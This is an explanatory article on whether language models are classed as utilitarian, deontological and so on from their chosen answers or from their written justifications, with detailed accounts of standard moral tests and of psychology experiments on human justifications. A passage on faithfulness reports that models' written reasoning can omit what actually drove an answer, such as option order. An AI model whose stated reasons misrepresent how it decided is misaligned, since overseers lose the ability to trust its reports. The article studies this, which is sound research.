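# Whether a language model's moral category depends on scoring its answers or its justifications

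## What does it mean to give a language model a moral category?

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). It answers a question by predicting one token after another. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. After this first training, people compare pairs of responses, and developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. This stage, called post-training, affects both what a model recommends on questions with a moral side and how it explains the recommendation.

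For several years, researchers have been giving language models moral tests, many of them borrowed from psychology and philosophy. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 such papers from 2020 to mid-2025 and estimated that the number was doubling roughly every 14 months. Researchers often use the test results to label a model, for example as "utilitarian", "post-conventional" or high on care. Such a label is a moral category.

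A moral category describes the kind of moral outlook that a model's results fit, whether or not anyone approves of that outlook. This differs from a grade, which researchers give by checking the model's answers against a reference, such as the majority view of a group of people or the opinion of experts. Of the 69 papers, 52 make some comparison of that kind.

### From a dilemma to an answer

Most tests begin with a short scenario. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested 28 models on 680 hard scenarios and 687 easy ones. In one of the hard scenarios, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die, and the child can refuse or assist. In one of the easy ones, a driver sees a pedestrian crossing the street and can slow down or accelerate.

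A model returns text, so Scherrer and colleagues needed a rule for matching each response to one of the two actions. Because a model's output is partly random and can change with small changes in wording, they also asked every question in six forms, using three wordings and two orders of the actions, and sampled several responses to each form. The "choice" they report is therefore a probability, calculated as the share of responses that matched a given action, averaged over the six forms. They are right to keep the quotation marks, because the word means only that the model's text names an action, without any claim about a mind behind the text.

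Other researchers restrict how the model can answer. Some use forced choices, which are questions that accept only one of the listed options, with no way to abstain. In a typical one from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), the model reads a dilemma and two actions and must reply with only "Action 1" or "Action 2". Another test in the same paper measures only the probability that the model assigns to each answer letter before it writes anything. Other researchers use questionnaires made up of Likert items, which are statements that the respondent rates on a numbered scale, such as from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models items such as "It can never be right to kill a human being", extracted the number from each reply and averaged the numbers into a score.

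Many tests also ask the model for written reasons. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) describe a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and which is about to kill one of two groups. The model must write step-by-step thinking in a "Scratchpad" and give a single letter as its "Decision" on whom the car should save. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, and collects a verdict and a one-paragraph explanation for each. A researcher can build a moral category from either the chosen options or the written reasons.

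### Scoring the option and scoring the reason

Answer scoring assigns a model a moral category based on the options or ratings it selects, while justification scoring uses the reasons it writes in free text.

Researchers most often contrast two categories from moral philosophy, consequentialism and deontology. Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong because of their outcomes. In its best-known form, utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Deontology is the view that duties, rights or rules can make an act right or wrong whatever its outcome. For example, a consequentialist may lie to spare someone harm, while a strict deontologist may refuse because they consider lying wrong.

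To score answers, a researcher counts how often a model picks the option that one of the two views would favour. If a car can save one person or five, the number of times the model saves the five gives a rough measure of how consequentialist its choices are. Scoring free-text justifications takes more work, because someone has to read each one and decide what kind of reason it contains. There are usually thousands of responses, so researchers commonly use a second language model, called a judge model, to classify them. Samway and colleagues gave their judge a list of 16 reasons, eight classed as consequentialist, such as saving the greatest number of lives, and eight as deontological, such as treating all individuals as morally equal.

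The judge in that study receives the written reasoning without the separate line that states the decision. The judge prompt in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) is more explicit. It instructs the judge to label the reasons the model gives, regardless of whether the final choice is consistent with them. Under rules like these, a model's reasons and choices can receive different labels. Only answer scoring is possible for the "decision models" that Landes (2026) tested in *Jev Meets the Trolley Problem*, because they output a choice with a probability and no words.

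Scoring answers is much more common than scoring justifications. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 68 evaluate the model's verdicts, but only 33 ask for a justification and 27 evaluate its quality.

The position of the reason in the response also matters. Because a model predicts each token from all the text so far, reasoning written before the answer can influence it, while an explanation written afterwards cannot. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) compares a prompt that asks for a bare moral label with one that asks for free-text reasoning and then the label. Samway and colleagues instead compared reasoning before the decision with explanation after it. When they told models to give the decision first and the scratchpad second, the models overwhelmingly wrote the scratchpad first anyway. The researchers suspected that the word "scratchpad" caused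 this, so they renamed that part "Reasoning" for the decision-first condition. Reasoning models, which developers train to deliberate at length before responding, write long reasoning before the decision even when the prompt asks only for a decision.

### An invented example

Suppose a model faces ten dilemmas in which it can save a larger or a smaller group, and gives exactly one reason for each choice.

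| | Reason appeals to outcomes | Reason appeals to duty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the larger group | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Saves the smaller group | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The model saves the larger group eight times out of ten, so its choice score is 8/10 = 0.8. Its reason score is the number of reasons that appeal to outcomes minus the number that appeal to duty, divided by the total, which gives (3 − 7)/10 = −0.4. The choice score runs from 0 to 1, with a midpoint of 0.5, and the reason score runs from −1 (all duty) to +1 (all outcomes), with a midpoint of 0. The raw numbers are therefore not comparable, but their positions relative to the midpoints are. The choices fall on the consequentialist side and the reasons on the deontological side. Without making any arithmetical mistake, a researcher who had only the answers would call this model consequentialist, and one who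 had only the justifications would call it deontological.

The five cases in the top middle cell choose the larger group but appeal to duty. With eight choices for the larger group and seven appeals to duty among ten dilemmas, at least five responses must combine the two. Such a response can be coherent. "Every person has an equal claim to rescue, so the car should save the five" appeals to a duty of equal treatment and arrives at the larger number. Deontology denies that the number of lives always settles the matter, but it does not tell people to save fewer. The example is therefore open to at least two readings. The model's text may express a duty-based outlook that happens to favour saving more people in these ten cases, or its justifications may have little to do with how its answers were produced, and a researcher cannot determine which from the two scores alone.

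Ten dilemmas would also be far too few in practice. A model that answered by coin flip would save the larger group in eight or more of the ten about 5% of the time, and would appeal to duty in seven or more about 17% of the time. Samway and colleagues used 640 dilemmas and sampled most models five times on each.

### What people use the label for

The mismatch matters because people use the label for more than summarizing test results. For example, they use it to compare models. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tests successive versions of OpenAI's models, along with models from other developers, on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, to see how moral judgement varies with design and changes with updates. In a blog post, *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*, the economist Alvin Roth (2026) quotes the abstract of another study, in which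 Christoph Engel, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Alison Kim tested models as possible aids to legal decisions. They call GPT-4 "outright utilitarian", find a strong utilitarian bias in Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo, and report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to human respondents. A court could easily use those descriptions to choose an assistant.

The other use of a moral category is to predict conduct. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning, starts by observing that users increasingly turn to language models for moral advice. Snoswell and colleagues add software agents, which act in a person's place and may meet ethical problems that nobody foresaw. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) reports on a study that compared models' choices between transplant patients with people's choices in earlier research. The models gave weight to different attributes than people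 did and showed little of the indecision that people express. *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) measured models' preferences about the long-term future, partly to evaluate the decisions that they might one day make or influence. In all of this, researchers use a test in place of situations that they did not observe.

To support a moral category, a test needs what psychologists call reliability and validity. Reliability is the consistency of its scores. A model should get much the same result when someone rewords an item without changing its meaning, or lists the options in a different order. But Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to a change of option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Validity is whether the test measures what it is supposed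 to measure. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, stresses that validity belongs to a particular interpretation of the scores, not to the test itself. A questionnaire that is valid for people is therefore not automatically valid for a language model, because the same score can mean something different when the respondent changes.

On this view, the step from "saved the larger group in 80% of dilemmas" to "is consequentialist" needs evidence, and evidence from later behaviour is especially useful. Ecological validity is how well a test score matches behaviour in realistic tasks. To measure it, researchers often rank several models by test score and again by behaviour, then compute a rank correlation, usually Spearman's ρ. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If two rankings of five models are identical, swapping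 two neighbours in one of them lowers ρ from 1 to 0.9.

### Agreement, prediction and cause

Three questions about answers and justifications are easy to run together, and evidence on one of them does not settle the others.

The simplest question is whether answer scoring and justification scoring put the same model in the same category. A researcher can answer it from the test responses alone, as with the invented model, for which the two methods disagree. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorts the written reasons of 13 models into stages of moral development and reports that in some of the models the stated justifications don't match the chosen actions.

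A score is predictive if it helps forecast what a model does in a separate task that isn't presented as a test of its values. Jung and colleagues, for instance, compared models' questionnaire scores with the advice the models gave on everyday problems, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), a test picks up statistical patterns rather than a meaningful trait unless its scores predict relevant outcomes. The scores for a model's answers and justifications can agree without predicting its behaviour. A model could always save the larger group and cite the number of lives, then give advice that ignores numbers. If the two scores disagree, either might still predict the model's behaviour, or neither might.

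A model's written reason may not have helped to produce its answer, even if the two match. Researchers call reasoning faithful when it reflects the process that led to the decision. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, describes experiments in which reordering the options of a multiple-choice question changed a model's answer, while the written reasoning gave a logical-sounding argument that did not mention the order. Reasoning may be unfaithful even when the model writes it before the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) presents evidence that on some reasoning tasks a simple classifier can predict the final answer from a model's internal activity before the model has written any reasoning.

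An unfaithful reason might still predict a model's answers well. If post-training gave a model the habits of talking about duty and giving cautious advice, the talk would predict the advice without causing it. To test for causation, researchers have to intervene in the process, for example by planting a mistake in the model's reasoning and checking whether it carries over to the answer. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers on moral competence and found none that investigated whether a model's justifications grounded its verdicts.

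## What do the standard moral tests score?

Psychologists designed most of these tests for people, and researchers later adapted them for language models. In an interview, respondents explain a decision in their own words, while in a questionnaire they may only circle a number. The tests differ in how much of the response is scored. People who take the Defining Issues Test, for example, first decide what someone in a story should do, but that decision doesn't affect the main score.

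### Kohlberg's Moral Judgment Interview

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg studied moral development by telling people stories and asking what the characters should do. In the best-known story, the wife of a man named Heinz is dying of cancer. A druggist has a drug that might save her, but charges $2,000 for a small dose, ten times what it costs him. Heinz can raise only about $1,000, and the druggist won't lower the price or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug.

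The respondent says whether Heinz should have stolen the drug, and the interviewer follows up with open-ended questions. Crain (1985) explains in *Theories of Development* that the main concern is the reasoning behind the answers. Elm and Weber point out in *Measuring Moral Judgment* that the questions are about what a person should do, not what the respondent would do in Heinz's place.

Coders then assign the reasons to stages. In his 1971 lecture *Indoctrination versus Relativity in Value Education*, Kohlberg describes six stages at three levels. He defines each under many headings, including the value of human life.

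| Level | Stage | What makes an act right | Why a human life has value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | Avoiding punishment and deferring to power | The person's status or possessions |
| Preconventional | 2 | Meeting one's own needs, partly by trading favours | Its use to that person or to others |
| Conventional | 3 | Pleasing or helping others and earning their approval | The affection of family and friends |
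| Conventional | 4 | Doing one's duty and upholding the social order | Its sacred place in a moral or religious order |
| Post-conventional | 5 | Respecting individual rights and standards that society has examined and agreed on | A universal right to life, and the community's welfare |
| Post-conventional | 6 | Following universal principles chosen by one's own conscience | Respect for every individual |

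Kohlberg held that he could define these stages independently of the particular decision a person makes. For example, he placed one of his respondents, a boy called Tommy, at different stages at 13 and 16, although Tommy's verdict had barely changed. At both ages, Tommy considered whether a doctor should end the life of a fatally ill woman who is in pain and asks to die. Both times he thought it might be best for her but hesitated because of her husband. At 13 he said that a man can get a new wife, though it isn't really the same. Kohlberg classed this as Stage 2 because it makes the woman's value depend partly on her use to her husband. At 16 Tommy talked about the relationship that a human being has to a family, which Kohlberg classed as Stage 3.

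People at the same stage can also reach opposite verdicts. Coders use Colby and Kohlberg's *The Measurement of Moral Judgment* (1987). According to Nisan and Koriat's *Moral justification of acts judged to be morally right* (1989), the scoring manual gives examples of reasons at every stage for both options in each of Kohlberg's dilemmas. At Stage 4, for instance, one respondent might say that Heinz must obey the law because society depends on it, and another that he must steal because a husband has a duty to his wife.

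The coding takes 17 steps, in which coders break the interview into separate judgements, match each one with examples in the manual, and work out a stage from the matches. Similar words can belong to different stages. In Elm and Weber's example, concern about the law is Stage 4 if the respondent cares about social order and Stage 2 if they are worried about going to jail. Kohlberg, in a lecture, puts obeying rules to avoid punishment at Stage 1, so even specialists sometimes assign similar reasons to different stages.

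The option a respondent favours slightly affects the score. Under the 1987 rules, reasons for the favoured option have a weight of 3 and reasons for the other option a weight of 2. Scores run from 100 (Stage 1) to 500 (Stage 5), since the later manual has no separate Stage 6. Suppose someone favours stealing the drug, and gives Stage 4 reasons for stealing it and Stage 3 reasons for obeying the law. Their score on that dilemma is (3 × 400 + 2 × 300)/5 = 360. If they gave the same reasons but favoured obeying the law, it would be (3 × 300 + 2 × 400)/5 = 340.

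A dilemma can also make one option easier to defend at a high stage. Nisan and Koriat had 49 high-school pupils choose between two options in a series of dilemmas. A month later, the pupils wrote the best justification they could for an option the researchers assigned. In all eight dilemmas that the researchers analysed, one option drew higher-stage reasons on average than the other, both from pupils who had chosen it and from pupils who hadn't. A person's stage score therefore depends partly on which side they defend, even though coders don't score the side itself.

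### The Defining Issues Test

The interview is slow and needs trained coders. In the 1970s the psychologist James Rest developed a multiple-choice alternative, the Defining Issues Test (DIT). Its first version contains six dilemmas, including Heinz's. For each one, respondents decide what the character should do, or answer "can't decide". They then rate the importance of 12 briefly stated considerations and rank the four most important.

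*DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) introduced a second version of the test with five updated stories and printed one of them. In a village in northern India during a famine, a father thinks about stealing food for his family from a rich man who is hoarding it. The 12 statements include one about whether a loving father would naturally steal, one about whether people should uphold the community's laws, and one about whether the theft would bring more total good for everybody. The statements are deliberately brief so that respondents have to fill in the rest of the argument from ideas they already have.

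A few statements sound impressive but are meaningless, such as "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?" Researchers discard the results of people who rank too many of these highly, because those people may be picking whatever sounds sophisticated.

The traditional result is the P-score, where P stands for "principled", an older word for post-conventional. The statement ranked first earns 4 points if it belongs to Stage 5 or 6, and the next three earn 3, 2 and 1 points on the same condition. Any other statement earns nothing. For a single dilemma, the researcher adds up the points and multiplies by 10:

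P = 10 × (4s₁ + 3s₂ + 2s₃ + s₄)

Here s₁ is 1 if the top-ranked statement is post-conventional and 0 if it isn't, and s₂, s₃ and s₄ are defined the same way for the second, third and fourth statements. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model ranks statements 12, 7, 3 and 9 as most important, in that order. Only 12 and 3 are post-conventional.

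| Place | Statement | Post-conventional? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | Yes | 4 |
| Second | 7 | No | 0 |
| Third | 3 | Yes | 2 |
| Fourth | 9 | No | 0 |

The P-score is 10 × (4 + 2) = 60, out of a possible 100. The formula doesn't include the decision, so a respondent who favours stealing and one who opposes it both get 60 if they rank the statements this way. The score would also be 60 whether statements 7 and 9 were about self-interest or about law and order. A newer index, N2, partly corrects for this by also comparing a respondent's ratings of self-interested and post-conventional statements.

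Even a random ranking earns some points. If four of the 12 statements are post-conventional, each ranked place has a one-in-three chance of holding one of them, and the expected score is 10 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1)/3, or about 33. This is why Tanmay and colleagues compare models with a random baseline.

A P-score of 60 means that post-conventional statements received 60% of the available points, not that the respondent is "at Stage 5". To turn the number into a category, researchers usually compare it with the scores of groups of people. In the sample that Rest and colleagues used for *DIT2*, the average P-score on the original test was 23.0 for ninth-grade pupils, 33.7 for final-year college students and 53.9 for graduate and professional students. A claim that a language model reasons like a graduate student rests on this kind of comparison.

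The DIT falls between answer scoring and justification scoring. Respondents only select from a list of considerations that bear on the decision, so a researcher can score the result by arithmetic, without a coder or a judge model. Thoma (2023) reports that the items were distilled from what people said in Kohlberg's interviews. A P-score therefore contains information about reasons that a count of decisions lacks, but only about reasons that someone else has put into words.

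Recognising a good reason is easier than producing one, so Elm and Weber expect people's reasoning to appear more advanced on the DIT than in the interview. They warn that researchers cannot convert scores on one into scores on the other. Kohlberg teased the DIT's users that it reminded him of alchemy. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) replied that people often cannot explain how they reach their judgements.

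Researchers can also use the decisions. *About the DIT*, a guide from the Center for the Study of Ethical Development, which distributes the test, lists a "utilizer" score for how well a respondent's top-ranked statements match their decisions. It also lists an index that counts how often the decisions match those of a high-scoring group of professionals in political science and philosophy. This index scores only the answers, and the P-score from the same answer sheet could support the opposite conclusion.

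With a language model, the order of the questions matters too. Tanmay and colleagues put the story, the statements and all three questions into one prompt, and varied the order of the statements and of the decision options to make 48 prompts per dilemma. The model had to give its decision first, then the ratings, then the ranking. It could consider the 12 statements when it decided, because they were already in the prompt. But it wrote the ranking afterwards, so in that respect the ranking resembles an explanation given after the decision.

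### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Vignettes

Moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Its standard questionnaire has 30 scored items, six for each foundation. In half of them, respondents rate from 0 to 5 how relevant a consideration, such as whether somebody was cruel, is to their moral judgements. In the other half, they rate their agreement with statements, such as the one Jung and colleagues gave to language models about never killing a human being.

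*The Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) gives a score from 0 to 30 for each of five foundations by adding up six ratings. Two further items only check whether people are paying attention. For politically moderate Americans, the averages are 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity. "High on care" can therefore mean higher than a model's other scores or higher than a comparison group's average. A model that scores 20 on care and 12 on everything else is high only in the first sense, because its care score is about average for these Americans.

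Like the DIT's ratings, the relevance items are about considerations, but people rate them without a story to respond to or a decision to defend, so their ratings are general claims about what matters to them. *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023) analysed responses from 464,229 people and found that a statistical model fitted much better when it allowed for the difference between relevance and judgement items. Adding both kinds into one total for each foundation hides that difference.

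A model's moral category also depends on which edition of the questionnaire is used. The revised version, the MFQ-2, has 36 items and replaces the single fairness score with separate scores for equality and proportionality, which is the idea that people should get what they have earned. A model that rates equality high and proportionality low would be hard to describe with the older version's single score. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports that the developers tested the MFQ-2 on 3,902 people from 19 countries.

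Each of the Moral Foundations Vignettes describes someone breaking a moral norm in a sentence or so, and the respondent rates how wrong the act is. In one of the loyalty vignettes, a man leaves his family's business to work for its main competitor. Researchers average the ratings for each foundation, so a respondent who finds such acts very wrong scores high on loyalty. Respondents do not give reasons for their ratings. Someone may condemn the man because his parents will lose their income, which is a concern about care, but their rating still counts towards loyalty.

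### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

The philosopher Guy Kahane and colleagues published the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale in 2018 to separate two ideas that people often combine under the word "utilitarian". Respondents rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 7. Five are about impartial beneficence, the view that everyone's well-being counts equally and that morality can demand large sacrifices of us. One of them, in paraphrase, is that we ought to give a kidney to someone who needs it, since we can be healthy with one. The other four are about instrumental harm, which means harming some people to help more people. One of these is that torturing an innocent person is acceptable if it would stop a bomb from killing hundreds.

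Researchers calculate an average for each subscale. A single utilitarianism score could be the same for two people who answer very differently. If one respondent answers 6 to all five statements about beneficence and 2 to all four about harm, and another answers 2 and 7, their averages over the nine statements are (5 × 6 + 4 × 2)/9 and (5 × 2 + 4 × 7)/9, which both come to about 4.2. The first would give away a kidney and refuse to torture anyone, while the second would keep the kidney and be willing to torture someone.

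### Sacrificial dilemmas and the Moral Machine

In a sacrificial dilemma, one person has to suffer or die for several others to live. In the standard example, the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can pull a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. The respondent says whether the act is acceptable, or whether they would do it. Researchers score respondents as more utilitarian the more often they accept the sacrifice.

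These dilemmas correspond mainly to the instrumental-harm half of the Oxford scale. They reveal little about whether the respondent thinks people should give up their comforts for strangers.

The Moral Machine is a website on which people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In a typical case, the car can continue straight and kill two elderly pedestrians, or swerve into a barrier and kill two young passengers. The dilemmas vary in features such as the number of lives at stake and whether the characters are young or old, human or animal, and crossing legally or illegally.

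For each feature, researchers estimate how much it changes the chance that the respondent spares a group. If a respondent spares the young group in 70% of otherwise balanced cases and the old group in 30%, the effect of youth is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An effect of 0 means that the feature makes no difference. The result is a list of preferences, which researchers must then match to a moral theory. Sparing more lives is consistent with consequentialism. Sparing people who cross legally could come from respect for rules or from a belief that cars that protect law-abiding pedestrians make roads safer, and researchers cannot tell which from the choices alone.

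### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic human values, including security, benevolence, achievement and power. The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures them indirectly, so respondents don't have to mention values or say that anything is good. In its 40-item version, each item describes a person, and the respondent rates from 1 to 6 how much that person is like them. One item for power, in paraphrase, describes someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things.

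Some people give high ratings to nearly everything, so researchers usually subtract each respondent's average rating over all the items from their score on each value. Suppose one person averages 5.0 on the security items and 4.6 overall, and another averages 4.0 on security and 3.2 overall. Their adjusted scores are 0.4 and 0.8. Security matters more to the second person relative to their other values, even though they rated it lower. The resulting category ranks the ten values by priority, and not all of these are moral in the ordinary sense, since a respondent can put achievement first without holding any view about right and wrong.

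### What each test scores

The table below sorts the tests by their usual scoring, which researchers can supplement. Dilemmas about self-driving cars, for example, are normally scored by choice, but Samway and colleagues used them to classify the reasons that models wrote. Readers therefore cannot tell from a test's name alone whether a model's category came from its answers or its justifications.

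| What researchers score | Test | What the respondent produces | Category that results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice | Sacrificial dilemmas | A verdict on harming one person to save several | More or less utilitarian |
| A choice | Moral Machine | A decision about which group a car should spare | Strength of preference for each feature, such as youth or number |
| A rating | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Ratings of relevance and agreement | Profile of moral foundations |
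| A rating | Moral Foundations Vignettes | Ratings of how wrong an act is | Profile of moral foundations |
| A rating | Oxford Utilitarianism Scale | Agreement with nine statements | Levels of impartial beneficence and instrumental harm |
| A rating | Portrait Values Questionnaire | Ratings of similarity to a described person | Order of priority among ten values |
| A ranking of supplied reasons | Defining Issues Test | A decision, 12 ratings and a top four | Percentage of post-conventional reasoning |
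| Reasons in the respondent's own words | Moral Judgment Interview | A decision and a spoken explanation | Moral stage |

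## Do people's justifications account for their judgements?

Justification scoring assumes that the reasons people give are related to how they judge. Psychologists tested this assumption years before anyone gave moral tests to language models. In the clearest experiments, they gave people two similar dilemmas and asked those who judged the two differently to explain why.

### Four runaway trains

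*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) analysed answers from about 5,000 visitors to a website. In each of four versions of the trolley problem, someone can save five people, but one other person will die as a result. Participants said whether it was morally permissible to save the five.

| Who acts | What they do | Share who call it permissible |
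|---|---|---|
| Denise | Turns the train onto a side track where it will kill one person | 89% |
| Frank | Pushes a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the train | 11% |
| Ned | Turns the train onto a side track where it will hit a heavy man, whose body will slow it | 56% |
| Oscar | Turns the train onto a side track where a heavy object will slow it, but a man is standing in front of the object | 72% |

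Denise's and Frank's cases differ in several ways; for example, Frank touches his victim and Denise doesn't. The researchers wrote Ned's and Oscar's cases to differ in only one way. Ned needs the man's body to slow the train, whereas Oscar's plan would work even if the man weren't there. According to the principle of double effect, causing harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. The gap between 56% and 72% fits that principle. Both figures cover only the first scenario each participant saw, so they come from separate groups of people.

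Participants later reread two of their scenarios and wrote a short justification for each answer. The researchers looked at 597 people who had judged Denise's act permissible but not Frank's. They counted a justification as sufficient if it named any real difference between the cases and gave it as the basis of the judgement. This rule was generous, since even the difference in the actors' sex would have qualified.

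They set aside 267 people who wrote nothing or added assumptions, such as that the five would hear the train and escape. Of the other 330, 70% failed to give a sufficient justification. Some wrote that it was a gut feeling. Others said that Denise should save five people instead of one, and that Frank shouldn't push the man because killing is wrong. But both cases involve one death and five rescues, so neither remark explains why the person answered them differently. A coder who labelled the two remarks separately would find one consequentialist reason and one deontological reason, and wouldn't notice the problem.

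The 70% figure leaves out 267 of the 597 participants, almost half of the sample. Some of them may really have based their judgement on an added assumption. Even if all 267 had a good explanation, about 39% of the full sample would still have failed to give one. Education made a modest difference, with 41% of those who had read some moral philosophy giving a sufficient justification, compared with 27% of those who hadn't.

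Very few people judged Ned's and Oscar's cases differently when they saw both in one sitting. The researchers therefore contacted earlier participants, an average of 20 weeks later, and showed them the case they had not seen. Of the 207 who replied, 68 judged Oscar's act permissible but not Ned's. The two coders set aside 45 of these, and 20 of the remaining 23 could not account for their answers. Hauser and colleagues regard this as their most striking result, but it is weaker evidence than the first comparison. The sample is very small, and some of the 23 may have changed their minds between the two cases, in which case they had no principle to report.

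### Which principles people can put into words

A larger set of matched pairs gave a more varied picture. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, had 332 people rate harmful acts and omissions in 30 scenarios, from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The scenarios formed 18 pairs, each of which tested one of three principles:

- **Action:** it is worse to cause harm by acting than by failing to act.
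- **Contact:** it is worse to cause harm by touching the victim than without touching them.
- **Intention:** it is worse to cause harm as a means than as a side effect.

On average, participants' ratings followed the expected principle in all 18 pairs, although the difference in one pair was not statistically significant. The researchers then asked people whose ratings fitted a principle to explain their ratings, and coded 526 justifications.

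| Principle | Gave a sufficient justification | Said they were unsure how to justify it | Denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Contact | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Intention | 32% | 22% | 17% |

People could usually explain why they judged an action more harshly than an omission, but they mostly couldn't explain their ratings when the two scenarios differed in intention. When the scenarios differed in physical contact, many people identified the principle but then rejected it. One participant felt "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". The difference between the principles remained when the researchers controlled for how far apart people had rated the two scenarios.

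A sufficient justification doesn't prove that someone reasoned from the principle they cite, because they could have worked out the principle when asked to explain their judgement. Cushman and colleagues therefore consider their method better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it. They also criticise Kohlberg's tradition for assuming that the principles people cite are the ones they use. Their results support that assumption fairly well for one principle and poorly for another, so how well a person's reasons match their judgements depends on which dilemmas a test contains.

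### Moral dumbfounding

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues had already described moral dumbfounding, in which people hold on to a moral judgement after running out of reasons for it. In their best-known scenario, an adult brother and sister have sex once, in secret. Both consent, they use two forms of contraception, and they feel closer afterwards. Most people call this wrong, but the usual objections, such as the risk of pregnancy or emotional harm, don't fit the story. Haidt took dumbfounding as evidence that moral judgements come from quick intuitions, and that people mostly reason afterwards to defend them.

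Edward Royzman and colleagues replied in 2015 that people who seem dumbfounded do have reasons, which the experimenter wrongly dismisses. A participant may not believe the story's claim that the act will do no harm, or may think that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody suffers. Royzman's team asked 53 people whether they held either view and excluded those who did. That left four dumbfounded people, and follow-up interviews about their inconsistencies reduced the number to one.

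McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, object that agreeing with a reason is different from having used it. In their example, a man turns down a swim because it is too much effort. When his friend adds that the beach will be crowded, he agrees, but the crowd played no part in his decision. They had 110 people judge the story and then explain their judgement in an open text box. The participants had already seen the statement about breaking norms for fun, but not the questions about harm. Later, 20 of them chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason".

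Under Royzman's rule, only 14 of the 110 people remained in the analysis, and none was dumbfounded. McHugh and colleagues then excluded people only if they had both written a reason and agreed with it. This left 52 people, of whom eight (15%) were dumbfounded. They also found a problem with relying on agreement alone. Of the 22 people who said the siblings had done nothing wrong, 12 had endorsed one of the two beliefs that were supposed to explain why others condemned them.

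Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but uncommon, even with a story designed to produce it. Most participants, 68 of the 110, said they could give a valid reason, but the experiment couldn't determine whether that reason had led to their judgement.

### Recognising a reason or producing one

The disagreement between Royzman and McHugh resembles an older one about whether to measure moral reasoning by what people can put into words, as Kohlberg's interview does, or by what they pick from a list, as the DIT does. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) argues that the interview underestimates people who understand more than they can explain, and that this is partly why it finds so little reasoning at Stages 5 and 6.

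In their article on the second version of the DIT, Rest and colleagues draw on research in cognitive science indicating that people can report the results of their thinking but not the process behind them. They compare moral knowledge to grammar. A three-year-old can speak and understand a language without being able to state its rules, and nobody concludes that the child doesn't know the language.

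Rest and colleagues also noticed that people's explanations varied suspiciously with the interviewer. Kohlberg's interviewees talked like the philosopher John Rawls, whose work had influenced Kohlberg. The people interviewed by Carol Gilligan, a feminist critic of Kohlberg, talked like feminists, and those interviewed by a third team said that they didn't deliberate at all. Rest and colleagues suggest that people may repeat what they have understood of current psychological theories. Language models may do the same, since the text they learn from probably includes those theories.

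Interviews can miss knowledge that people have, but letting them choose from a list of principles can make it look as if they used a reason they didn't. Hauser and colleagues considered whether their participants would have found the right principle if given several to choose from. They replied that this wouldn't show that people had reasoned from the principle, because they might only be looking for one that fits a judgement they have already made.

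### Selling defective goods

In 2005, the psychologists Krebs and Denton proposed replacing Kohlberg's theory with a more pragmatic one, based on everyday social behaviour and the norms that help people cooperate. Gibbs (2006) agreed that they had raised some legitimate questions but called their proposal "at best premature". A central issue is whether people reason at much the same stage in every situation. Kohlberg thought they mostly do. Krebs and others had earlier argued that people can reason at several stages and choose among them partly to suit the situation and their own interests.

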